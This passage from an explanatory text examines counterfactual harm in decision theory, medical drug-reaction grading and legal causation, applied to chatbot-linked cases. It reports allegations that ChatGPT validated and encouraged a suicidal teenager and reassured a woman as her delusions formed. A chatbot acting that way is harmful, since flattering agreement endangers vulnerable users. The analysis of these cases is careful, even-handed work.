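| Well either way | 80% | 65% |
| Score if harm and rescue count equally | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Score if harm counts double | +0.05 | −0.10 |

If harm and rescue count equally, the score is the average benefit of C, and the company doesn't need to know how many people C harms. If harm counts double, the score is 0.05 minus the share harmed, so the company should switch to C only if it harms fewer than 5% of people. These two rates alone are consistent with any share harmed from 0% to 15%. Recording people's characteristics in the trial may narrow that range, but an experiment that gives each person one response can rarely reduce it to a single number.

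The score also depends on which response the company starts with. If the company already used C, and C and B differed as in the right-hand column, switching to B would rescue 15% of people and harm 20%, for a score of −0.25. Switching in either direction would then look like a mistake, so the company should keep whichever response it already had.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two meanings of harm. *Counterfactual harm* means that a person does worse under a treatment than they would have done without it. *Interventionist harm* means giving someone a treatment that has worse results on average for people with the same relevant characteristics. By the interventionist definition, C harms someone only if it is worse for some recognizable group, which a trial can check. They point out that doctors can meet the usual standard of care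 by prescribing either of two treatments with equal average results, even if some patients would have done better on the other.

### The case for counting it

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that doctors care about harm to individual patients that average outcomes leave out. In their example, a disease kills half of the people who go untreated. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A drastic drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. But half of the patients killed by the drastic drug, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without treatment. Richens and colleagues say that doctors would prefer the mild drug because it kills nobody.

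They define harm and benefit relative to a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is how good the outcome is for the person, then

expected harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(chosen action))]

expected benefit = E[max(0, U(chosen action) − U(default))]

The benefit formula counts only gains and the harm formula counts only losses, so gains to some people don't cancel losses to others. The benefit minus the harm equals the average gain from the action. To give harm extra weight, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the average outcome. Since the average already counts harm once, λ = 1 makes it count double. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses *default* differently, to mean a level of well-being assigned to each situation.

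Their main result is about AI systems that maximize a score based only on the situation, the action and the outcome that followed. Standard machine learning uses scores of this kind. A developer could steer such a system away from the drastic drug by penalizing a death after that drug more than a death after the mild one. But if the drugs' effects changed, the same penalty could favor the wrong drug. Richens and colleagues proved that every such score has this weakness, provided that people care enough about outcomes and there are at least two alternatives to the default. For some change in the actions' effects, a system that maximizes the score may choose an action that does more harm than another with equal or better average results, even if it retrains after the change. The theorem doesn't show how likely such a change is in practice.

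An investment example shows why avoiding risk is not enough. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximizes the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalizes variation in the return never chooses the guaranteed $10, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. This assistant treats losses from ordinary market swings the same as losses it causes. An assistant that penalizes harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's expected return.

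Richens and colleagues also applied their method to a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomized trials. In the model, a dose somewhat below the one with the best average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit to symptoms by only 2%. Trials can't show how the same patient would respond to different doses, so these figures depend on the model's assumptions about that. The theory mostly takes such a model as given. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper limit on harm. For response C, that limit is 15%, and a company that used it and counted harm double would stay with B.

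### A drug that men are right to refuse

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl give a medical example in which the share of people harmed can be worked out from data. As *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* presents it, a drug raises the recovery rate in a trial from 21% to 49%, in both women and men. Outside the trial, people choose whether to take the drug, and 70% of each sex do.

| | Women | Men |
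|---|---|---|
| Take the drug and recover | 19% | 49% |
| Take the drug and don't recover | 51% | 21% |
| Refuse the drug and recover | 21% | 21% |
| Refuse the drug and don't recover | 9% | 9% |
| Would recover only with the drug | 28% | 49% |
| Would recover only without the drug | 0% | 21% |

The last two rows come from combining the trial results with data on people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, as in Tian and Pearl's method. In the trial, 49% of men recover with the drug. When men choose for themselves, those who take the drug and recover also make up 49% of all men, so none of the men who refuse it would have recovered with it. But 21% of all men refuse the drug and recover, so it would have harmed them. Similar reasoning shows that the drug harms no women. Mueller and Pearl conclude that an analysis of average effects would miss the danger to men.

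Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn object to what might follow from this. If a doctor counts harm three times as heavily as benefit, the drug's score for men is 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.14, so the doctor withholds it. Only 21% of men then recover, whereas 49% would if they all took it. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

A better policy is to ask each man what he would choose and follow his choice. In this example, 70% of men would then recover, and the drug would harm nobody. This policy doesn't require anyone to weigh harm against benefit. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024), a reply to Mueller and Pearl, shows that average effects also reveal the danger if we calculate them separately by what people would choose. The drug lowers the recovery rate by 70 percentage points among men who would refuse it and raises it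 by 70 points among the others.

They also prove that trial data and data on people's own choices together show that a treatment must harm someone if and only if the same data show that it is worse on average for those who would choose it or for those who would refuse it. This is a strong answer to the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect harm. It doesn't settle whether harm should count extra once detected, because even a group that does better on average may include people whom the treatment harms.

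Both analyses require the people in the trial to be similar to the people outside it, and Dawid and Senn doubt that this is realistic. They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis patients with two nearly identical parts. Some centers compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen, and others compared it with ibuprofen. The patients in the two parts differed in important ways from the start, and results differed between the parts even among patients who took lumiracoxib. Differences between a trial and ordinary medical practice are likely to be larger.

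### The price of avoiding harm

Sarvet and Stensrud argue that when the outcome is death, policies that give counterfactual harm extra weight will in general cause more people to die. Such a policy tries to minimize deaths, as an ordinary policy does, but under additional limits that depend on people's response types. Adding limits can't reduce the smallest achievable number of deaths and may increase it. In the cough example, a company that stays with B to avoid harming people lets five more people in every hundred get worse.

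A defender can reply that it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that nobody can find out their own response type, except in extreme cases, so nobody can check afterward how well a policy that treats killing as worse did by its own standard. But anyone can check a policy based on average outcomes by counting deaths. They say they don't endorse either approach, though nearly all of their objections are to the counterfactual one.

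The case for C seems especially strong if nobody can tell in advance whom it would harm. Each user then faces a 20% risk with B and a 15% risk with C, and so has good reason to want C. If the company chose B to protect the unknown people whom C would harm, it would expose every user to a higher risk. If some users know that a crowded clinic is dangerous for them, perhaps because they have a weak immune system, a trial can estimate the average effect for that group. The company can then send them B without giving harm any extra weight.

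Someone who still wants to give harm extra weight has to decide what to do when the share harmed is unknown. If harm counts one and a half times as much as rescue, switching to C scores between −0.025 and +0.05, while staying with B scores 0. A company that wants the best worst case should stay with B. A company that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should choose C, because it could lose at most 0.025 by wrongly choosing C but as much as 0.05 by wrongly staying with B. Sarvet and Stensrud note that more data wouldn't generally remove such disagreements, and that people who care only about average outcomes don't have this problem.

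### Rankings that go in circles

With more than two options, repeatedly switching to one that harms fewer people than the last can lead back to the first option. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) illustrates this with three invented treatments for tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
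|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1), for 1/6 of patients | Latent tuberculosis (4), for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), for 1/2 | Cured with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), for 5/6 | Cured without side effects (6), for 1/6 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off and the rest worse off. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. So a doctor who wants to help at least as many patients as she harms can switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Each switch seems acceptable, but together they leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than if she had done nothing.

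This happens because the rule counts how many people are better or worse off but ignores by how much, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding side effects. Sawant and Stensrud recommend giving each outcome a value and comparing averages, which always produces a consistent ranking, but the ranking depends on the values. One reasonable-looking set puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses the order.

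The example doesn't refute every way of counting harm. Richens and colleagues' method accounts for the size of each loss and, if the default stays the same, gives each option a single score, so the rankings can't form a cycle. Cycles become possible when each newly adopted treatment becomes the default for the next comparison, as can easily happen when medical standards change or a company updates its chatbot every few months.

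### What it takes to be consistent

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the extra weight on harm against the charge that it is irrational. They start from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to define consistent choice under uncertainty:

- *Completeness*: the decision-maker can compare any two prospects.
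- *Transitivity*: if she likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then she likes P at least as much as R.
- *Independence*: if she prefers P to Q, she also prefers a lottery between P and R to the same lottery with Q in place of P.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some lottery between P and R is better than Q, and another is worse.

A prospect usually describes only the outcomes that might occur. Koch and colleagues also include what would have happened to the same people under the other options. They show that someone who satisfies the four axioms for these richer prospects acts as if she were maximizing an average score that can depend on counterfactual outcomes. Choosing C in the left-hand column of the first table and B in the right-hand column is then consistent, because the two columns are different prospects.

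Ordinary decision theory requires an axiom beyond the four basic ones. It says that two prospects are equally good if they involve the same choice and the same chances of each outcome, even if they differ in what would have happened otherwise. Dawid and Senn in effect accept this axiom, and people who give harm extra weight reject it. The four basic axioms don't settle which side is right.

The axioms also don't help the company find out which column is true. Koch and colleagues consider a weaker version of the extra axiom, under which a decision-maker may care about the rates under every option but not about how one person's outcomes under different options are related. Trial data are enough to calculate the average score for such a decision-maker. But with only two options, her choices always match those of someone who ignores counterfactuals. So if the company wants a rule for choosing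 between B and C that a trial can always evaluate, considering counterfactuals won't lead to any new recommendations, though it can when there are three or more options.

Koch and colleagues accept that pairwise choices can go in circles if we look only at the treatments themselves, but argue that their axioms still hold because choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment is a different prospect from choosing them over weak ones. This avoids a contradiction but doesn't settle which treatment to give the patient. Considering all three options together always gives a consistent ranking, although the order of two may then depend on a third that isn't available.

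They also respond to an objection based on Gelman and Mikhaeil's Russian roulette example. Suppose a rule counts being saved by the safer, seven-chamber gun only half as much as being saved by the six-chamber one. If the two spins are independent, choosing the safer gun would save 1/7 of players and kill 5/42 who would have survived with the other. The safer gun's score is 1/2 × 1/7 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the rule recommends the more dangerous gun.

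Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or require cash bail. Bail raises the share of defendants who aren't rearrested from 83% to 86%. If we again assume independence, it prevents rearrest for 14% and causes it for 12%. A judge might reasonably refuse to impose bail given these numbers. But the example is persuasive largely because bail burdens people. An ordinary score could include that burden as a downside of bail, without considering what would have happened to anyone under the other decision.

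Gelman and Mikhaeil propose working out each person's chance of survival under each option before weighing harm. By this method, C harms nobody if it lowers everyone's risk from 20% to 15%. Koch and colleagues object that these chances can be put into the scoring formula in several ways. One version ranks the safer gun higher and another ranks the more dangerous gun higher, although the two versions agree whenever the outcomes are certain. They also show that Gelman and Mikhaeil's version can violate the independence axiom.

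### Limiting harm from an AI's short list

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines AI systems that help people classify things such as images or illnesses. The system gives a person a short list of possible answers, from which they must choose. This can improve accuracy on average, but it harms a decision if the person would have been right without the list and is wrong with it.

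Part of this harm is easy to measure. If the correct answer isn't on the list, the person is certain to get it wrong. Researchers can therefore have people answer without help and count how often they choose a correct answer that the list would have left out. But a list that contains the correct answer could still mislead someone who would have been right alone. Straitouri and colleagues rule this out by assuming *counterfactual monotonicity*, which means that someone who would choose correctly from a longer list would also choose correctly from any shorter version that still contains the correct answer. Nobody can test this assumption, because it compares two choices by the same person in the same situation.

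A weaker assumption, *interventional monotonicity*, requires only that people be at least as likely to succeed with the shorter list. An experiment can test this assumption, but under it the harm can only be narrowed to a range. Suppose people working alone classify 77 of 100 images correctly, and the system's list would omit the correct answer for 3 of those. Of the 23 they get wrong, the list would include the correct answer for 20. Under the stronger assumption, the list harms 3% of decisions. Under the weaker one, it harms between 3% and 23%, because it could mislead people on up to 20 more images they would get right alone if it helped them on the 20 they would get wrong.

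Using the stronger assumption, Straitouri and colleagues designed a method that keeps average harm below a chosen limit. They tested it on data from two studies in which people identified noisy pictures, with 16 possible answers. Every system that shortened the list of answers caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a limit of 1%. If the same pattern held in a hospital, adopting that limit would mean accepting more wrong diagnoses overall. Under the weaker assumption, the range of possible harm was often wide.

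### What an AI's choices reveal about harm

A developer might also want to know whether an AI system expects its own actions to harm people. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer could learn about this from the system's behavior. They treat the system as if it acted on an internal causal model of the world, and define its beliefs as the probabilities that model implies. They assume that it chooses the actions with the best expected results and correctly predicts how often each outcome follows each action.

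Even with these generous assumptions, Bellot and colleagues found that a system's behavior generally gives only a range for how much harm the system believes it causes. In the cough example, a chatbot might correctly expect 20% of people to get worse after B and 15% after C. Its internal model could imply that C harms nobody or that C harms 15% of people. The chatbot would choose C in both cases, because C has better results on average.

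A system's behavior is even weaker evidence about its fairness. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if its expected result for a person would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, such as a different sex. Whatever the system does, its internal model could imply that its decisions are perfectly fair, and the range of possible unfairness is always as wide as the outcome scale.

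## How do doctors and courts decide what caused a single case?

When a patient develops a rash after taking an antibiotic, her doctor can't observe what would have happened without the drug, but still has to decide whether she can safely take it again. If she sues the manufacturer, a court has to find for one side or the other. Doctors and courts have procedures for such cases. These procedures use facts about the single case that the rates from a clinical trial leave out, such as when the symptoms began and what else could have caused them, and include rules for what to conclude when those facts aren't enough. Lawyers are now applying the legal procedures to deaths that followed conversations with chatbots.

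### How doctors grade a suspected drug reaction

Many drug-safety centers sort reports of suspected side effects into the four main categories of the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden.

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease and other drugs can't explain the event | Plausible response, confirmed by re-exposure if necessary |
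| Probable | Reasonable | Disease and other drugs are unlikely to explain it | Reasonable response; no re-exposure needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Disease or other drugs offer a plausible explanation | Not required |

To count as certain, the event must also be a specific, recognized kind of reaction. Two other categories cover reports that need more data and reports that nobody can assess.

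*Withdrawal* means stopping the drug to see whether the reaction goes away, and *re-exposure* means giving it again to see whether the reaction comes back. Together they are a version of Holland's repeated experiment on a single unit, and they need the same assumptions. The reaction must not come and go by itself, and the first dose must not change how the patient reacts to the second. A rash that appears an hour after every dose and fades in between is good evidence that the drug caused it. A headache that returns once is weaker evidence, because headaches often return anyway. Re-exposure can be too dangerous to try, and after a death neither test is possible.

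The other common tool is the Naranjo scale, from *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Naranjo and colleagues, 1981). A rater answers ten questions and adds up the points. "Don't know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event occur after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
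| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient received a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find the drug at toxic levels? | +1 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
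| Did the patient react similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means the drug was a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Suppose the rash began after the antibiotic (+2), faded when the patient stopped taking it (+1) and has no other likely cause (+2). The total is 5, or "probable". If the drug is already known to cause rashes (+1) and the doctor saw this rash (+1), the total rises to 7. It reaches 9, or "definite", only if the rash returns with a second course (+2).

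Naranjo and colleagues tested the scale on 63 suspected reactions, with two physicians and four pharmacists as raters. When the raters used their own judgment, pairs of them chose the same category for 38% to 63% of the cases. With the scale, they agreed on 83% to 92%. The scale did less well in later tests on some kinds of reaction. Raters assessing liver injuries, for example, agreed with each other less often when they used the Naranjo scale than when they used one designed for the liver. By 2008, a systematic review had counted 34 methods for assessing drug reactions, none of them universally accepted.

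High agreement shows that raters apply the rules in the same way, but not that the rules give the right answer. Researchers can compare the scores with experts' opinions, but not with what would have happened to the same patients without the drug. The points are also a convention. The data don't require a returning symptom to count exactly twice as much as a fading one, and "probable" doesn't mean a measured probability above 50%. The Uppsala centre warns in its guidance that its categories can't prove a connection or accurately measure how likely it is.

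### A psychosis that came back

These tools weren't designed for chatbots, but the same reasoning applies. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) that includes both a withdrawal and a re-exposure. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without enough sleep, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

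During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother. It warned that it could never replace him and that it was not possible to fully download his consciousness. But it also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later, she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. Her delusions resolved with treatment and she went home after seven days, but the delusions returned three months later.

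The other possible causes started and stopped at the same times as the chatbot use. If only the chatbot use had changed, this sequence would be strong evidence that it was the cause.

| | Before the first admission | In the hospital | Before the second admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Intensive use of GPT-4o | No use reported | Extensive use, later of GPT-5 |
| Methylphenidate (a stimulant) | Taking it | Stopped | Restarted |
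| Venlafaxine (an antidepressant) | Taking it | Tapered | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |
| Sleep | Very little | Medication available | Little, because of air travel |
| Delusions | Appeared | Resolved | Returned |

The Naranjo scale can't separate these suspected causes. Under a literal reading, the chatbot gets 2 points because the delusions followed its use, 1 because they resolved during the break, 2 because they returned afterward, and −1 because other causes could explain them. The total is 4, or "possible". Methylphenidate gets one more point because stimulants are already known to cause psychosis, and its total of 5 counts as "probable". A stricter rater would answer "don't know" to the questions about withdrawal and re-exposure, because so much else had changed. The chatbot would then score 1 and the stimulant 2, making both "possible". In the WHO-UMC system,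 "possible" also seems right for the chatbot, because other drugs or an underlying illness could explain what happened.

The re-exposure was also to a different product, since Ms. A's account had switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues write that her second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. They think this supports the view that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal.

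Her chat logs are better evidence about the first episode because they contain part of the mechanism. Pierre and colleagues conclude from them that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role in the formation of her delusions". The chatbot answered Ms. A's questions and reassured her as she became more convinced, which a television can't do for a patient who believes it is sending her messages. Still, she was already looking for a digital version of her brother that she was "supposed to find", so the idea may have come before the encouragement.

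The logs are also better evidence that the chatbot shaped the content of Ms. A's delusions than that it made her psychotic. Without the chatbot, she would probably not have come to believe in quite the same way that her brother was waiting for her in a computer, but she might still have become psychotic that week, with delusions about something else. People who say that a chatbot "caused her psychosis" often mean that she would not have become psychotic without it, but the evidence they offer is about the content of her delusions.

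### A known poison and a missing conversation

The medical cause is much clearer in some cases. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to a hospital believing that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced it for three months with sodium bromide he bought online. Bromide is toxic in large amounts and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, compared with a normal upper limit of about 7. He recovered in the hospital.

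A blood test of this kind can take the place of re-exposure because it shows that the poison was present in a quantity known to produce these symptoms, which leaves few other explanations. There is no comparable test for the chatbot's contribution. Pierre and colleagues summarize the case as psychosis from bromide that the man took "at the suggestion of an AI chatbot", but his doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, without a specific health warning. Their query shows that a chatbot could have given such an answer, but not what this man had asked or read.

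If we had the missing chat log, the rest of the reasoning would be fairly easy. Hardly anyone replaces table salt with bromide, so if the chatbot suggested it, the man probably wouldn't have done it otherwise. In the same way, a restaurant invented by a chatbot would explain why someone drove to a parking lot. The argument about bromide is a little weaker because the man was already looking for a chloride substitute and might have found it on another website. If he asked only about cleaning products, where bromide can be a reasonable substitute, we would describe the chatbot's part in the poisoning differently.

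### Press reports rarely mention other causes

Most people learn about such cases from the news, which often leaves out the details doctors need. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) reviewed 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026. The articles covered 36 cases in which someone's mental health deteriorated or reached a crisis around the time they used a chatbot. The researchers recorded the causal wording of 61 of the articles.

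| Wording | Articles |
|---|---|
| "Alleged" | 33 |
| "Contributed to" | 14 |
| Unclear or implicit | 7 |
| "Caused" | 5 |
| "Associated with" | 2 |

Reporters were therefore more careful with their verbs than one might expect, probably in part because so many of the stories were about lawsuits. But they often left out rival explanations. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly noted any, and 57 did not. In 38 articles, the person's history of mental illness was unknown or not mentioned. A reader applying the Naranjo scale would have to answer "don't know" to most of the questions.

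The articles give no sign that reporters kept their strongest wording, "caused", for the best-documented cases. Of the five articles that used the word, one relied mainly on chat logs, two on family testimony and two on other or unknown sources. The only article based mainly on police or medical records used unclear or implicit wording. Five articles are too few to establish a pattern.

Twenty-five articles also gave no clear interval between chatbot use and the outcome. Twenty placed the outcome within 48 hours of use, 5 within days or weeks, and 11 after months or longer. Even a short interval is weak evidence of causation when someone used a chatbot every day, because anything that happened to them would have happened within 48 hours of a conversation.

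Chung and colleagues also warn that the articles can't show how common such harm is. Nobody knows how many users the cases came from, and reporters mostly cover extreme cases. Of the 61 articles with a recorded outcome, 35 reported a suicide, but several articles could describe the same death. The researchers recorded whether legal action was mentioned for 45 articles, and 42 of those mentioned a lawsuit, so the best-known cases may be the ones that reached a lawyer.

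### What a plaintiff has to prove

American courts usually divide the causal question in two when someone sues over a drug or chemical. *General causation* is whether the exposure can cause this kind of harm in people, and *specific causation* is whether it caused the plaintiff's harm.

The cough trial would settle general causation, because more people got worse after reading that the cough could wait than after reading that they should see a doctor. Equal rates would not have ruled out general causation, since harm to some people can cancel out protection of others. Specific causation is harder to establish because it concerns the probability of causation for one person, which could be from one third to 1 given the trial's results.

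Courts usually decide specific causation with the *but-for test*, under which the defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. In terms of potential outcomes, the plaintiff had a bad outcome and would have had a good one without the conduct. A plaintiff seeking damages has to show that this is more likely than not, which lawyers often express as a probability above 50%. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the defendant wins, a rule that lets courts decide the case but adds no information about what happened.

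The woman with the cough would probably lose if she had only the trial's results, because they don't show that the probability is above one half. Her case would be much stronger if her browser history showed that she had been about to book an appointment, since that could raise the lower limit above one half. Expert witnesses also use details of the individual case. They list the causes that could explain the plaintiff's illness and try to rule out all but the alleged one, much as a doctor does with a suspected drug reaction.

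The comparison also depends on what the defendant is accused of. If a company is accused of failing to add a warning, the jury has to imagine the same chatbot with the warning, not a world without chatbots. A user who would have ignored the warning loses on causation, even if she would not have been harmed if she had never opened the app.

California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 case in which the state's supreme court endorsed this test. A 12-year-old boy had drowned on a trip with another family, and the jury found that the adults had been negligent but that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The court objected to that phrase because jurors could take it to mean the cause nearest in time or place.

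Under California's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the but-for test still applies. The main exception is when independent causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. If two people light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, neither person can escape liability by arguing that the other fire would have burned it down anyway.

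The choice of cause matters here too. In the earlier example of five reassuring answers about a cough, no single answer made a difference, although all five together did. If all five came from one company, a court could treat them together as the company's conduct rather than examine each one separately.

California courts have relaxed the test further when nobody could meet it. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the state's supreme court considered how people with cancer could prove causation when they had inhaled asbestos from several manufacturers' products. No one can tell which fibers started a tumor, so the court allowed plaintiffs to show that a product was a substantial factor in their total dose, and so in their risk of cancer. A manufacturer can therefore be liable for contributing to the risk without proof that its fibers caused the tumor. Courts have not yet decided whether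 anything similar should apply to chatbots.

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court wrote that someone whose negligence contributed to a suicide is generally not liable if the person who died could still understand and control the act. But someone who intended to cause serious distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the death. This rule is about responsibility as much as causation, so a company could win even if the jury were sure that the person would have lived but for the company's negligence.

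### When does a doubled risk prove causation?

As a rule of thumb, some courts treat an exposure as more likely than not to have caused an exposed person's illness if it at least doubles the risk of that illness across a group. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people become ill without the exposure and 20 in 1,000 with it. Ten of the 20 cases, or 50%, are then extra, and any higher rate among exposed people would raise that share above half.

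In 1995, a federal appeals court applied this rule to the morning-sickness drug Bendectin in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case under California law. The families' experts were prepared to testify that the drug could cause birth defects, but none of the statistical evidence showed that it more than doubled the risk. The court held that their evidence was not enough to show the drug had probably caused these children's defects.

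The share of extra cases is only a lower limit on the probability of causation, so a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that the exposure probably had no part in someone's illness. A relative risk above 2 is more informative if the study was sound and the plaintiff resembles the people in it.

The cutoff can also produce large differences in compensation from small differences in risk. Suppose again that 10 in 1,000 people would become ill anyway, and that every extra case is a person the exposure harmed. If 19 become ill with the exposure, 9 of them (47%) are extra cases, and nobody wins. If 21 become ill, 11 of them (52%) are extra cases, and all 21 win. The company therefore pays nothing when it harms 9 people, but compensates 21 when it harms 11. Paying each person a share of their losses in proportion to the probability that the exposure caused their illness would avoid this jump, but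 would also compensate people the company hadn't harmed.

Facts about the plaintiff can raise or lower the probability, so the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, advises courts against requiring a doubled risk. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a California appeals court reinstated a jury's verdict for a man who had developed bladder cancer after taking a diabetes drug. His expert relied on studies that had found more than a doubled risk, but also considered the man's history, including smoking. The court held that the expert didn't have to rule out other causes that were merely conceivable.

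Courts can't apply the rule to psychosis or suicide after chatbot use because no relative risk has been established. It can't be calculated from press reports, and comparisons of users with nonusers are unreliable because people in distress may use chatbots more. Exposing people to potentially dangerous replies in an experiment would be unethical, although an experiment could test whether a safer version of a chatbot reduces distress. Lawyers in the current cases therefore depend heavily on transcripts and testimony.

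### Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI

The best-known of these cases concerns Adam Raine, the 16-year-old Californian mentioned earlier, who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims that the product was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users and was negligent. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

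The parents allege that ChatGPT began as a homework assistant and went on to encourage and help their son to end his life. Courthouse News reports their claim that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", because OpenAI had built it to validate whatever he expressed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint also says that OpenAI could have detected dangerous conversations, stopped them and directed users to help, since it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. The complaint implicitly compares what happened to the boy with what would have happened if he had used a chatbot that ended these conversations.

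In a court filing of November 25, 2025, OpenAI wrote that a full reading of Adam's chat history "shows that his death, while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of its reasons. The company says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. It also says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

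The boy's history of suicidal thoughts is relevant because it makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But the chatbot may still have made a difference, since someone already at risk may be more easily affected by what he reads. California law generally holds a defendant responsible for harm to an unusually vulnerable person, even if a healthier person would not have suffered it. So the jury would have to decide whether the conversations contributed to this particular boy's death, not whether they would have endangered an average user.

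The 100 referrals are evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but counting them doesn't measure the combined effect of all its messages. The referrals could have reduced the danger while other messages increased it. They might even help the parents, who could argue that the system had detected the risk and that OpenAI should have made it stop.

The parents' opposing claim has the same gap. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged someone, and perhaps that he acted on a message soon after reading it, but not what he would have done if the conversation had ended. Other evidence could help answer that, such as whether he had tried to talk to someone else and what the chatbot replied when he mentioned it. A "full reading" of the chat history can't by itself establish either side's claim about causation, because the history contains only the conversations that took place.

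### The California cases in December 2026

The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' suit, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. Coordination means one judge manages the cases together. OpenAI supported the petition, while Matthew Raine opposed it.

In July, there were about two dozen of these suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December 1, there were 33 before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). None of them has a reported finding on whether ChatGPT caused a death or injury.

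The plaintiffs who requested coordination argued that the cases had enough in common despite individual differences. They blame the same features of ChatGPT, including its memory of personal details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with users. In the terms used earlier, they are mostly complaining about a policy, not a single message. Evidence about whether such a design can endanger users could be used in every case, but a finding that it can would not establish what happened to each person. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* calls causation a case-by-case question because many factors influence suicides.

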